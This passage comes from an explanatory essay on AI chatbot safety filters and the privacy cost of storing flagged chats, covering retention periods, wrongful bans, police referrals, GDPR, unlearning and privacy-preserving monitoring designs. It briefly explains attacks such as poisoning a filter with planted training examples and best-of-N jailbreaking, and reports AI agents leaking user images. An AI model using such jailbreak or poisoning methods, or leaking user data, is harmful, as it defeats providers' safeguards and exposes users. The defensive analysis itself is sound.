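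Huang and colleagues argue that a system like this can't combine fast adaptation, good performance on ordinary requests and resistance to planted examples. Their own result with the hardened model makes this claim seem too strong, at least for simple attacks. But speed and safety do conflict, since every check takes time and gives a new jailbreak longer to spread.

To test a batch's effect, the engineers train one version of the filter with the new examples and one without, then compare them on trusted test data that nobody outside the company can influence. They reject the batch if the version trained on it does worse. An average over all requests can miss damage to a single subject. Suppose one request in 1,000 concerns a particular subject, and planted examples make the filter block every one of them. If the false positive rate was 0.1% before, it rises only to about 0.2%. Someone might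 put that down to chance, although the service has become useless for that subject. The test data therefore need enough harmless requests on each subject, and enough examples of each old attack, to reveal damage limited to one of them.

Human confirmation, as in the system that Ming and colleagues describe, adds another barrier. Reviewers are good at spotting a supposed attack that makes no sense, but they are less likely to notice a slight imbalance across hundreds of examples that each look normal. Their review therefore can't replace the test of the whole batch.

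If a damaged filter reaches users, the provider can quickly restore an earlier version, but this removes protection against every attack the filter has learned to block since then. The planted examples also remain in the stored training data, so the next round of training could bring the damage back. To prevent this, engineers need a record of which examples went into each version and where they came from. They can then delete the suspect batch and everything generated from it, and retrain on the rest.

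## What it costs people when records of harmful intent are kept

A provider has to store what people asked for, sometimes for years, to investigate attackers and retrain filters. Many of these records are harmful-intent data: they suggest that a person wanted to do something harmful, whether or not they did. A blocked-request log records what people typed, whereas a bank's fraud file usually concerns a payment that somebody made. The log is stored next to an account that usually has an email address and often a payment card.

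Harmless requests can make up half of the log or more, and people send them for different reasons. A novelist wants to know how a character could poison a dinner guest. A toxicologist asks nearly the same question for work, a teenager asks it after watching a film, and someone who is suicidal asks how much of the poison would be fatal. Because people explain themselves to a chatbot, the rest of the conversation may mention an illness, a failing marriage or an employer.

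AI models write some of these records too. In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", notes on possible risks that ChatGPT uses as context when it answers. The summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations, so some presumably contained mistakes. If a summary recorded the novelist's plot as a real plan, ChatGPT might treat the novelist as a possible threat in a later conversation.

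### How long companies keep flagged chats

The table lists the retention periods from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, OpenAI's guide for developers, and Google's 2025 terms. An API is the interface through which developers' programs use a model.

| Service | Record | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, consumer accounts | Ordinary chat that the user deletes | Up to 30 days after deletion |
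| Claude, consumer accounts | Text of a flagged chat | Up to 2 years |
| Claude, consumer accounts | Safety scores of a flagged chat | Up to 7 years |
| OpenAI API | Abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts, answers and filter results | Up to 30 days by default |
| Gemini API | Prompts and answers kept to detect misuse | 55 days |
| Gemini app | Chats that human reviewers have read | Up to 3 years |

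All three companies make exceptions. OpenAI can keep API logs for longer if the law requires it or if the company needs the logs to protect its services or other people. It also keeps images for manual review if they may show child sexual abuse, even for customers with zero data retention. Anthropic's business customers have separate terms, including a 30-day rule for its most capable models.

In 2025, OpenAI's rule was to remove deleted ChatGPT chats within 30 days unless it needed them for legal or security reasons. The company evidently keeps some records of banned users much longer, since it could still reassess one account eight months after banning it.

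An automatic flag is enough to trigger Anthropic's longer retention periods, so they also apply to people the filter flags by mistake. Suppose it wrongly flags the novelist's chat in December 2026. Anthropic could keep the text until December 2028 and the score until December 2033, so for the last five years it would have the score without the text that could show the score was wrong.

Anthropic lets consumers decide whether it may train its models on their chats, unless the chats are flagged. According to an undated version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, the company uses flagged chats to train its safety classifiers and internal generative models. It first separates the text from the user's ID, though it can reconnect the two to enforce its rules.

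This exception makes sense because attackers would be among the first to opt out if they could, and the filter would lose its most useful examples. But the novelist can't opt out either, and a wrongly flagged chat may be the one a person most wants to keep private.

### What the appeal figures show

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. It received about 52,000 appeals and overturned about 1,700 bans, or 3.3% of the appeals. The rate in the first half of the year was about 2.9%.

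There was only one appeal for every 28 bans, so the error rate among the other bans is unknown. If all the other bans were correct, about 0.1% of bans were wrong. If the other bans were wrong as often as appeals succeeded, there would have been about 47,000 wrongful bans.

The true number could lie outside that range. People with a good case are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 47,000 too high. But Anthropic reviews its own decisions and may uphold some bans that an independent reviewer would reverse. Some people may also have opened another free account instead of appealing.

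Bans are also a poor measure of errors in the log. Anthropic bans accounts for several reasons, including use from unsupported countries, and it doesn't ban everyone whose chat it flags. Someone who is wrongly flagged but not banned has no ban to appeal and may never learn that the record exists. Anthropic's rules don't set a shorter retention period for people who win an appeal.

### Staff access and leaks

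Somebody has to read flagged chats to find the filter's mistakes, and this reduces the privacy of the people it wrongly flagged. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says trained reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and patterns in the person's behaviour over time. OpenAI limits reviewers' access and binds them to confidentiality, but the work can still be intrusive. In Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, a former worker compares it to reading people's diaries for a living.

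Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ordinary chats to help improve the model's answers. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Reviewers looking for misuse need more context than these contractors, so it is harder to hide a user's identity from them.

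Staff can also abuse their access. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia after he looked up information about critics of its government. A government that wanted to discredit an opponent could find a list of that person's flagged chats even more useful.

Chat data has already leaked from OpenAI, although the known case did not involve a log of flagged requests. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026) reported in *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* that OpenAI's own AI agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. The agents had access to the images because the company trains its models partly on anonymised user data. People familiar with its practices told the reporters that anonymisation can miss identifying details.

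A stolen log of flagged chats would be well suited to blackmail, and users couldn't take back what they had written the way they can change a stolen password. In 2020 a hacker who had stolen the records of about 33,000 patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, demanded money from individual patients and published some of their therapy notes.

### Court orders and police demands

A court can override a company's promise to delete chats. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company over copyright and wanted the logs as evidence. OpenAI's general duty to keep new chats ended that September. In November Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million de-identified conversations, and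 a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

Users' chats became evidence simply because OpenAI had them, even though the publishers were not looking for people with harmful intentions. The preservation order did not affect business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no stored chats of theirs to preserve.

Police and other government agencies can also ask for chats. Between January and June 2026, OpenAI received 146 requests for the content of users' data, 620 for other information and 28 emergency requests, according to its *Trust & transparency*. These numbers are small for a service with more than 900 million users, but one request can cover several accounts.

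Police may also start with a prompt and ask who wrote it. In 2025 Forbes reported that US investigators had used a warrant to ask OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user. They believed the user ran websites for child abuse material, and the user had told an undercover agent about two prompts. Both prompts were harmless, and one was about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from Star Trek. A legitimate investigation can therefore use a stored chat that has nothing to do with the suspected crime, and the same method would work against someone who wrote an anonymous political leaflet.

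### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The strongest argument for keeping these records and acting on them comes from a school shooting in Canada. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at the local secondary school before taking her own life, DW reported.

In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a woman who later carried out a school shooting in Canada. Its abuse detection had identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (Associated Press, 2026). In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained that human reviewers had considered telling the police but had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required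 for a referral (O'Leary, 2026). After the police named the attacker, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account.

Some staff may have wanted to make the referral. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) says that employees debated it after the system flagged her conversations several times. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that the review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused. No court has tested these allegations, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026). Relatives of the victims had already sued, and *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports another 30 lawsuits from witnesses.

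OpenAI has since changed its rules so that it can refer someone who has not mentioned a target, a method or a time. Mental health experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account if it were discovered today. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

It is unclear exactly when the criteria changed. O'Leary said they had changed over the previous several months, and Global News asked for a date but got no answer. If OpenAI relaxed the criteria before the shooting, it might have found the account by applying the relaxed criteria to people it had already banned.

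Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). Solomon later said OpenAI had agreed to do so, but the company did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). A provider can do such a review only if it has kept a year of flagged messages.

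British Columbia argues that one phone call could have prevented the shooting. The police would have had almost eight months to investigate the threat, and they could have combined the chats with whatever else they knew about her. A company that sees only the chats will find it hard to judge how dangerous someone is.

OpenAI already had the record in June 2025, and its staff had read it. The case therefore supports referring more of the most worrying accounts to the police, but gives much less support to storing every flagged chat for longer. The strongest arguments for long storage are that it lets a company reassess old cases and recognise banned people who return.

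Hindsight also makes the decision look easier than it was. OpenAI has not disclosed how many similar accounts it banned that summer, or how many of their owners later hurt anyone. If one in 1,000 did, referring all of them would have sent the police to 999 people who were not going to attack anyone for each one who was. No one outside the company can judge how clear the warning was, because OpenAI has refused to give British Columbia the chats.

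### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or only about one for every 4.5 million of its 900 million users. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters and did not report how many referrals led to arrests or charges. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing error rates.

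One referral led to the arrest of a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. OpenAI told the FBI about two months of chats in which, according to the police, he planned to kill his eight-year-old son. The FBI told the Brazilian authorities, and state police arrested him on June 19, 2026, the day before they believed he would act. InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), which carries BBC reporting, reports that police found four bottles of unidentified substances and a noose. The officer in charge said the search had confirmed everything OpenAI reported. The man denies that he meant to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot.

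He spent 54 days in custody and had not been charged by the time of the report. After his release he had to wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son. The referral may have saved a child's life or put a man in jail for things he would never have done. Even a full investigation may not show which, because police stopped him before anyone could know whether he would act.

His lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages and left out ChatGPT's replies. If this is true, it is a serious gap, because police need the replies to put a violent message in context. The message could be part of a story the model had suggested, or it could follow several attempts by the model to calm him down.

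The lawsuits may push companies to make too many referrals, because a provider that fails to report a future killer can face dozens of claims and a public inquiry into its conduct, while most of the harm from reporting a harmless person falls on that person. Publishing how many referrals turned out to be unfounded would help correct this imbalance.

### Self-censorship

People may stop asking some questions if they know that a company may store and report them. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism fell suddenly after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance. Reading those articles was legal, and most of the readers were presumably curious or studying. Penney studied the effect of government surveillance, though, and a company's log could have a larger or smaller effect.

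The effect on chatbot users may have been small so far because many don't know that anyone reads their chats. Someone who works with users' prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing what they type. As more people hear about police referrals, some will become more careful.

When requests are logged, attackers can move to a model on their own computers, while most honest users will not ask at all. This matters most for people in distress, who might otherwise have told a chatbot something they could not tell anyone else. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Someone who has violent thoughts and wants help controlling them has no such assurance, because OpenAI does refer cases where it sees an imminent risk to others.

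### What European law allows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data. Anthropic's policy relies on "legitimate interests" to detect misuse. This basis has a three-part test:

1. The company has a real and lawful interest, such as preventing attacks.
2. It needs to use the data to serve that interest.
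3. The person's interests and rights do not outweigh the company's.

A provider can easily pass the first part, but whether it passes the second depends on what it keeps and for how long. Investigators need to know which account sent a request, but engineers retraining a filter usually need only the text. The provider should therefore remove account details from the training copy, under the rule of data minimisation. The rule of storage limitation forbids keeping data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. A provider could justify keeping a confirmed attacker's record for years because attackers return, but it would struggle to justify keeping the novelist's score for the same reason.

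A record stripped of its user ID is still personal data under the GDPR if the company can restore the ID. Anthropic's policy allows for restoring the IDs removed from flagged training data, so that data remains personal data as long as the company has the means to do so.

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, sex life, political opinions, religion and a few other subjects. The EU's Court of Justice reads this broadly. In 2022 it ruled that publishing the name of someone's spouse could fall under Article 9 because it indirectly revealed the person's sexual orientation. A refused question about fatal doses may similarly reveal that someone is suicidal. A company that relies on legitimate interest to keep such data also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

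Article 10 of the GDPR lets a company process data about criminal convictions and offences only under official control or where EU or national law authorises it with safeguards. It is less clear whether a refused prompt is covered. The Court of Justice decided in 2019 that information about criminal proceedings is covered even if the proceedings never establish that the person committed the offence, and British law expressly includes alleged offences. But a filter's score is less like a criminal accusation, because asking a question the filter blocks is often legal.

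A record probably becomes more likely to count as data about an offence as staff add their conclusions. A filter's score of 0.71 for biology is hard to describe that way, but a reviewer's note written for the police, saying that a named man is planning to murder his son, comes much closer. Providers therefore have a legal reason, as well as a moral one, to store filter scores separately from investigators' findings.

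Users also have the right to know what happens to their data. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that the Court of Justice has made the company that collects the data responsible for telling them. People can object to the use of their data and ask the company to delete it. The company can refuse an objection if it shows compelling reasons, and stopping a dangerous attacker would normally be one. A harmless user who was wrongly flagged has a much better case, but can only object if they know about the flag.

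### Reporting duties in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, but federal law requires a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. Since 2024, providers have had to preserve the reported material for a year, up from 90 days.

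Federal law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material they find, but not to search for it. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes OpenAI's investigators as looking for it "as required by law", but OpenAI and Anthropic both choose to scan for it. OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, about 160 times the number of government requests it received for user data. No comparable federal duty covers a user who talks about shooting people, so each company sets its own threshold for reporting such users.

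Even a duty with such a clear purpose can harm innocent people. In 2022 the New York Times described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his small son's swollen genitals for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and the company reported him and closed his account. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account, which held years of his emails and photographs.

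### Why deletion does not reach a trained filter

Training changes a filter's settings slightly for each example. In the simplest version, one step looks like this:

new settings = old settings − step size × slope of the loss on the example

The slope shows how changing each setting would change the filter's error on that example. Once training has adjusted the settings, the filter works without the text. If Anthropic deletes the novelist's chat the next day, the settings stay the same. Anthropic acknowledges this in its retention rules for consumers who allow training. A deleted chat will not go into future models, but it remains part of models already trained and of training runs under way.

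Self-labelling can also pass what a filter learned from the chat on to the next filter. If a model wrote 67 synthetic variants of the chat, deleting the original would leave all 67 in the training set.

Training text is hard to recover from a filter that produces only a score, although researchers have shown that an outsider can sometimes work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The risk is greater when a company trains a generative model on flagged chats, because such models can reproduce passages they have memorised. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous.

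The certain way to remove a record's influence on a filter is to retrain the filter without it. In a method called sharding, engineers divide the training data into, say, 20 parts, train a separate small model on each, and combine the models' outputs. To remove one record, they retrain only the model that was trained on it, which takes about a twentieth of the work of retraining on all the data. However, each model is trained on less data, so the combined filter may be less accurate.

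Removing a person's data is more practical for filters than for large chatbots, because filters are small and providers retrain them often. A provider that trains each version from the same base model, as Sangfor does, could leave deleted records and their variants out of the next round. It would need to know which person each example came from, but removing user IDs from training data is meant to destroy that link. The provider could keep the link in a separate, closely guarded file, but that file would be a list of people the filter had flagged for suspected harmful intent.

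## Detecting misuse across requests while storing less

Under zero data retention, the provider's filters still check each request from a business customer as it arrives, but the provider keeps no text to compare with later requests. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed publicly about whether they could safely offer their strongest models on these terms.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began storing all prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, for 30 days. Customers could keep zero data retention for older models, but they had to turn on storage in any workspace that used the new ones. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* limits who can read the text. No employee has access by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read a conversation in certain cases, such as when an automatic system flags it, and a log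 they can't edit records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

The company argued that some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will work. If each version had an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter, sending 300 would give the attacker a 95% chance of at least one success. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that some attackers had used credentials stolen from business customers, and that this is hard to detect without looking for unusual traffic.

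OpenAI agreed about the problem. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gives an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect.

These examples require different amounts of storage. To catch best-of-N jailbreaking, a provider could count how many of an account's requests the filter had blocked in the past hour, without keeping any text. Houze's example is harder because a filter might pass both conversations, so the provider has to keep some record of what each one meant. Neither company's announcement reports how many attacks this kind of monitoring catches that single-request filters miss.

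Thirty days is also a short time for a patient attacker. If someone asked for one step of a plan every ten days, the logs would hold only three or four steps at any time. And if engineers discovered a new jailbreak in August, they could not search June's unflagged traffic for earlier uses of it.

### Customers object

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on private questions, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic had predicted that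 the retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if competitors did not follow, but called it essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

OpenAI, its main competitor, did not follow. On August 19, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

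Bloomberg reported the next day that Anthropic would soften its rule. The company announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on September 1 alongside Fable 5.1, and Axios covered the launch in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). More than 100 customers contributed to the design, including members of a security group for large US banks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes the group's president, Scott DePasquale. The questions the customers settled included "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look".

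### How the designs differ

Both new systems can keep the text out of the provider's own storage while letting the provider's software go on checking it:

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | With Anthropic, or with the cloud company that supplies Claude | In the customer's storage, or encrypted on OpenAI's servers | In the customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses this |
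| Who holds the keys | Anthropic by default; eligible customers can add their own | The customer, in the version on OpenAI's servers; optional in the customer's own storage | The customer, if it chooses this |
| What runs on the text | Automatic checks across requests | Automatic checks across related requests | Automatic checks on a rolling window of traffic |
| What the provider receives | The text itself | The category and severity of an alert | Not specified in the announcement |
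| Who reviews a flag | Approved Anthropic staff | The customer | The customer; Anthropic's staff need not be involved |
| How a customer can appeal | Not specified in the policy | By sharing relevant text with OpenAI | Not specified in the announcement |
| Exceptions | Anthropic keeps flagged text, and text the law requires, for longer | OpenAI keeps and reviews images that may show child sexual abuse | Not specified in the announcement |

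Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's summary of OpenAI's technical guide, gives more detail on the version that uses the customer's storage:

1. A filter refers an exchange for closer checking, or a sampling rule selects it.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's storage, where they expire after 30 days. The customer must not set its storage to delete them sooner.
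3. OpenAI keeps an index entry that points to the record, but no copy of it.
4. When the automatic checks raise an alert, OpenAI receives only its category and severity.

So a customer with zero data retention may still have a 30-day record of some of its prompts, and the customer is now responsible for protecting that record. A court could also order the customer to hand it over. The DeepLearning.AI article asks whether someone suing the AI company could get the record too, and neither company had answered that question.

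Sources disagree about how long customers must keep text under Anthropic's system. The DeepLearning.AI article reports that the 30-day requirement remains, while The Stack reports that customers will follow their own retention policies. Anthropic's announcement mentions a rolling window but doesn't give its length. Customers can separately choose to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automatic review, so Anthropic's staff might still read flagged text from a customer that chooses only its own storage.

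### What the companies have released

OpenAI began introducing its system on September 22, according to Convective, and has since published the technical paper it promised. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for a particular model, with written notice. It can then do one of two things:

- Under "Private Retention", OpenAI stores the customer's text in encrypted logs on servers it manages, and no person reads them unless the law requires it.
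- Under "Safety Retention", which OpenAI can use when it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may keep the text its classifiers flag and have people read it.

Anthropic's system seems to be further behind. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists Fable 5.2 from November 9, still describes a phased rollout beginning in the autumn. Until then, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic still filters each request and can withdraw this arrangement, but it has apparently given up monitoring these customers' text across requests, which it called essential in August. It may consider the risk acceptable because it decides who is eligible. The June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use these models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After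 Customer Pushback*.

### What the provider can no longer learn

Suppose the developer of the yeast inventory app works for a company that uses OpenAI's system. She pastes in her commit hashes and triggers the biology filter. OpenAI receives an alert with the category "biology" and a medium severity. Its engineers can't tell from the alert that hashes caused the mistake, even if hundreds of other customers have the same problem. The company's own security team can see the hashes, but has little reason to tell OpenAI about them after dismissing the alert.

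Customers who do share text are likely to share an unusual sample. In the earlier example, the filter blocked 950 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones. Suppose customers share 10% of the harmless ones, because they want OpenAI to stop blocking them, and only 1% of the harmful ones, because these are embarrassing:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Harmless share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All blocked requests | 950 | 999 | 51% |
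| Requests that customers share | about 10 | about 100 | 91% |

Engineers who assumed the shared requests were typical would think the filter was wrong nine times out of ten and might loosen it too much. To correct for this, they would have to guess how likely customers were to share each kind of request.

New jailbreaks are even harder to find. The filter in this example also let through 50 harmful requests. Anthropic's 30-day rule would store all 50, so an audit could look for them. If OpenAI's system stored only flagged exchanges and a random 1% of the rest, it would keep an average of 0.5 of the 50. A slower detector might recognise one and raise an alert, but OpenAI would still lack the wording it needs to write synthetic variants and retrain the filter.

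The loss may be modest if attackers use the same jailbreaks everywhere. OpenAI still keeps ordinary developers' logs, and both companies store consumer chats, so a template that spreads widely will appear in text they can read. They are more likely to miss methods that only business customers encounter, such as ways to misuse an agent that works inside a bank's network. Investigators would lose more than engineers who retrain filters would, because the rule was not meant to supply training data and Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission.

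### When customers police themselves

A customer has good reason to investigate a flag quickly when it is the victim, as when someone steals its credentials or an agent starts deleting its files. Its reviewers can also check whether an employee was authorised to test a system, which the provider would struggle to tell from the text alone. Anthropic adds that many of these customers work under rules about who may see legal files, unpublished financial information or drug-safety reports, and that their own staff already have the required training and clearance.

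The arrangement works badly when the customer is the attacker or profits from an attacker. In Anthropic's chikungunya case, if a flag had gone only to the platform, its operators, who were already working around Claude's refusals, would have learned what the filter could detect. They had also reached Claude through partners with zero data retention. Anthropic temporarily lets some products built on Claude offer zero data retention to their own eligible business customers, so checking eligibility properly matters a great deal.

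OpenAI's design gives the provider more control because OpenAI also receives the category and severity, and can use them to decide whether to act against an account. But if it suspended a hospital, for example, it would be acting without knowing whether the alert was right. The hospital could appeal by sharing the text, though a dishonest customer could submit a harmless substitute. To prevent this, a provider can store a cryptographic hash of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The provider can then check the submitted text against the hash, which reveals little about a long prompt.

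Some customers will also find it difficult to investigate misuse themselves. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, interviewed in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), argues that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer. Large banks already have teams for this, but a company with ten employees probably doesn't. Gogia considers OpenAI's design feasible because security companies have long worked from such signals. Verification, Gogia thinks, is the harder problem.

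DeepLearning.AI's article raises a similar doubt about both companies. Even if employees can't see the text, as promised, the company's software can, because it has to decrypt the text to check it. When the article appeared, neither company had published an independent audit or the criteria it used to decide what was unsafe. The article, which discloses that Andrew Ng sits on Amazon's board, prefers the rule it expects large cloud companies to follow, that they don't look without a warrant, a court order or something similarly predictable. That rule would protect privacy better, but a provider that followed it strictly could not look for attacks until someone else reported them.

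Sending flags to the customer can also make things worse for employees. If the filter wrongly flags an employee's question about malware, they have to explain it to their employer instead of being one of many strangers in an AI company's log. Anthropic's system is meant to look for serious misuse, such as developing cyberattacks or biological weapons, so it should not flag most people who ask awkward personal questions at work.

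### Keeping scores without the text

A provider could delete every prompt and keep only the account, time, category and filter score. These records would be enough to catch the best-of-N attacker, whose account would show hundreds of high scores in a short time. But the provider would probably miss the person in Houze's example, whose two questions might each score as low as an ordinary administrator's.

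Scores also lose value when the filter changes. If engineers kept only last month's scores, they can't run a new filter on that month's text to look for attacks the old one missed, and reviewers can't check whether any of the scores were wrong.

The provider could instead keep an embedding of each request, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. This would let it compare Houze's two conversations, but an embedding can reveal much of the original text. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues reconstructed 92% of short passages exactly from their embeddings.

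### Summarising groups of conversations

Anthropic introduced Clio in 2024 to study how people use Claude without having staff read individual chats. It works in stages:

1. A model summarises each conversation and notes features such as its topic and language.
2. Software groups similar summaries.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group, with instructions to leave out personal details.
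4. The system removes groups that come from too few people or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.

Analysts see only the surviving descriptions. In Anthropic's test on almost 20,000 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

Clio can help engineers find a filter's mistakes by showing where the filter's scores disagree with what a group of conversations is about. Anthropic found that its filters had missed some harmful requests for translations. They had also wrongly flagged job seekers who wanted help with their CVs and people discussing fights in Dungeons & Dragons. An engineer could use a description of such a group to write new training examples without copying anyone's chat.

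The same process revealed a network of accounts producing spam to influence search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but many accounts used prompts with a similar structure. Acting on such a finding requires tracing the conversations back to accounts, so Anthropic gave a few authorised staff more access for safety work. This access reduces privacy for the people behind those accounts.

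Clio hides small groups to protect people's privacy, so it can miss a new jailbreak while few people are using it. If the minimum were 20 accounts, a method used by three attackers would either not appear or be merged into a larger group whose description might not mention it. Clio also needs text to summarise, and Anthropic left some organisations with zero data retention out of its analysis. A provider could summarise each conversation before deleting it, but a detailed summary can be almost as revealing as the original.

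### Adding noise to the results

Clio's protections depend on a model following instructions and noticing private details. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. The analyst adds random noise to the results, so that they would be almost as likely if any one person's data were missing:

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

D and D′ are any two sets of records that differ only in one person's data. M is the analysis, including its noise, and S is any set of possible results. A smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, one person's data can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely, and with ε = 1, at most about 2.7 times.

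Suppose a provider wants to publish how many accounts used each jailbreak, counting each account under only one jailbreak. With ε = 1, the standard method adds noise that typically changes a count by one or two. This hardly affects a count of 950, but a count of three could easily come out as one or five.

The name of a rare jailbreak can be revealing in itself, because it would not be in the report if nobody had used it. One solution is to publish a name only when its noisy count passes a threshold:

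threshold = 1 + ln(1 / 2δ) / ε

δ is the chance that a name used by only one account appears in the report. With ε = 1 and δ of one in a million, the threshold is about 14. A jailbreak used by 30 accounts would almost certainly appear in the report, while one used by three accounts would appear about once in 135,000 reports.

Repeated reports weaken the privacy guarantee. Someone whose data contributed to 30 daily reports, each with ε = 1, could have a total ε of 30, which offers practically no protection. To keep the total at 1, the provider would have to add 30 times as much noise to each report, which could hide even fairly common attacks.

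Differential privacy also can't be used to catch a particular person. Suppose a report with ε = 1 would name a certain account 0.1% of the time if its owner had sent nothing. If the owner had instead sent 1,000 attacks, the report would name the account at most 0.27% of the time. The guarantee protects attackers as well as honest users, so it suits a report on trends better than a decision to ban someone.

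A filter trained with this guarantee could likewise learn a jailbreak that hundreds of people had used, but hardly anything from a single person's example, which Rapid Response relies on. A provider could apply the guarantee to customers' ordinary traffic and train normally on attacks from its own testers. *Urania* (2025), by Google researchers, combines differential privacy with a Clio-like system, but any such system has to leave out whatever only a few people do.

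### Checking text inside secure hardware

With secure hardware, a provider's software can check every request while the customer controls which software has access. Some processors keep a program's memory encrypted as it runs, so the operator of the machine can't read it. They can also prove to an outsider which program is running, a feature called remote attestation. A monitoring system could use it like this:

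1. The provider gives the customer the monitoring program, and the customer or an auditor inspects it.
2. The processor loads the program and signs a statement containing the program's hash.
3. The customer's key server checks the statement and releases the decryption key only if the hash matches the approved program.
4. The program decrypts the text, looks for patterns across requests and sends out only the agreed signal.

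This would answer part of DeepLearning.AI's objection, because the customer could verify what the software does with the text. Tetali, who heads an OpenAI team that builds private infrastructure, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such methods give stronger guarantees than a written policy. The talk lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges.

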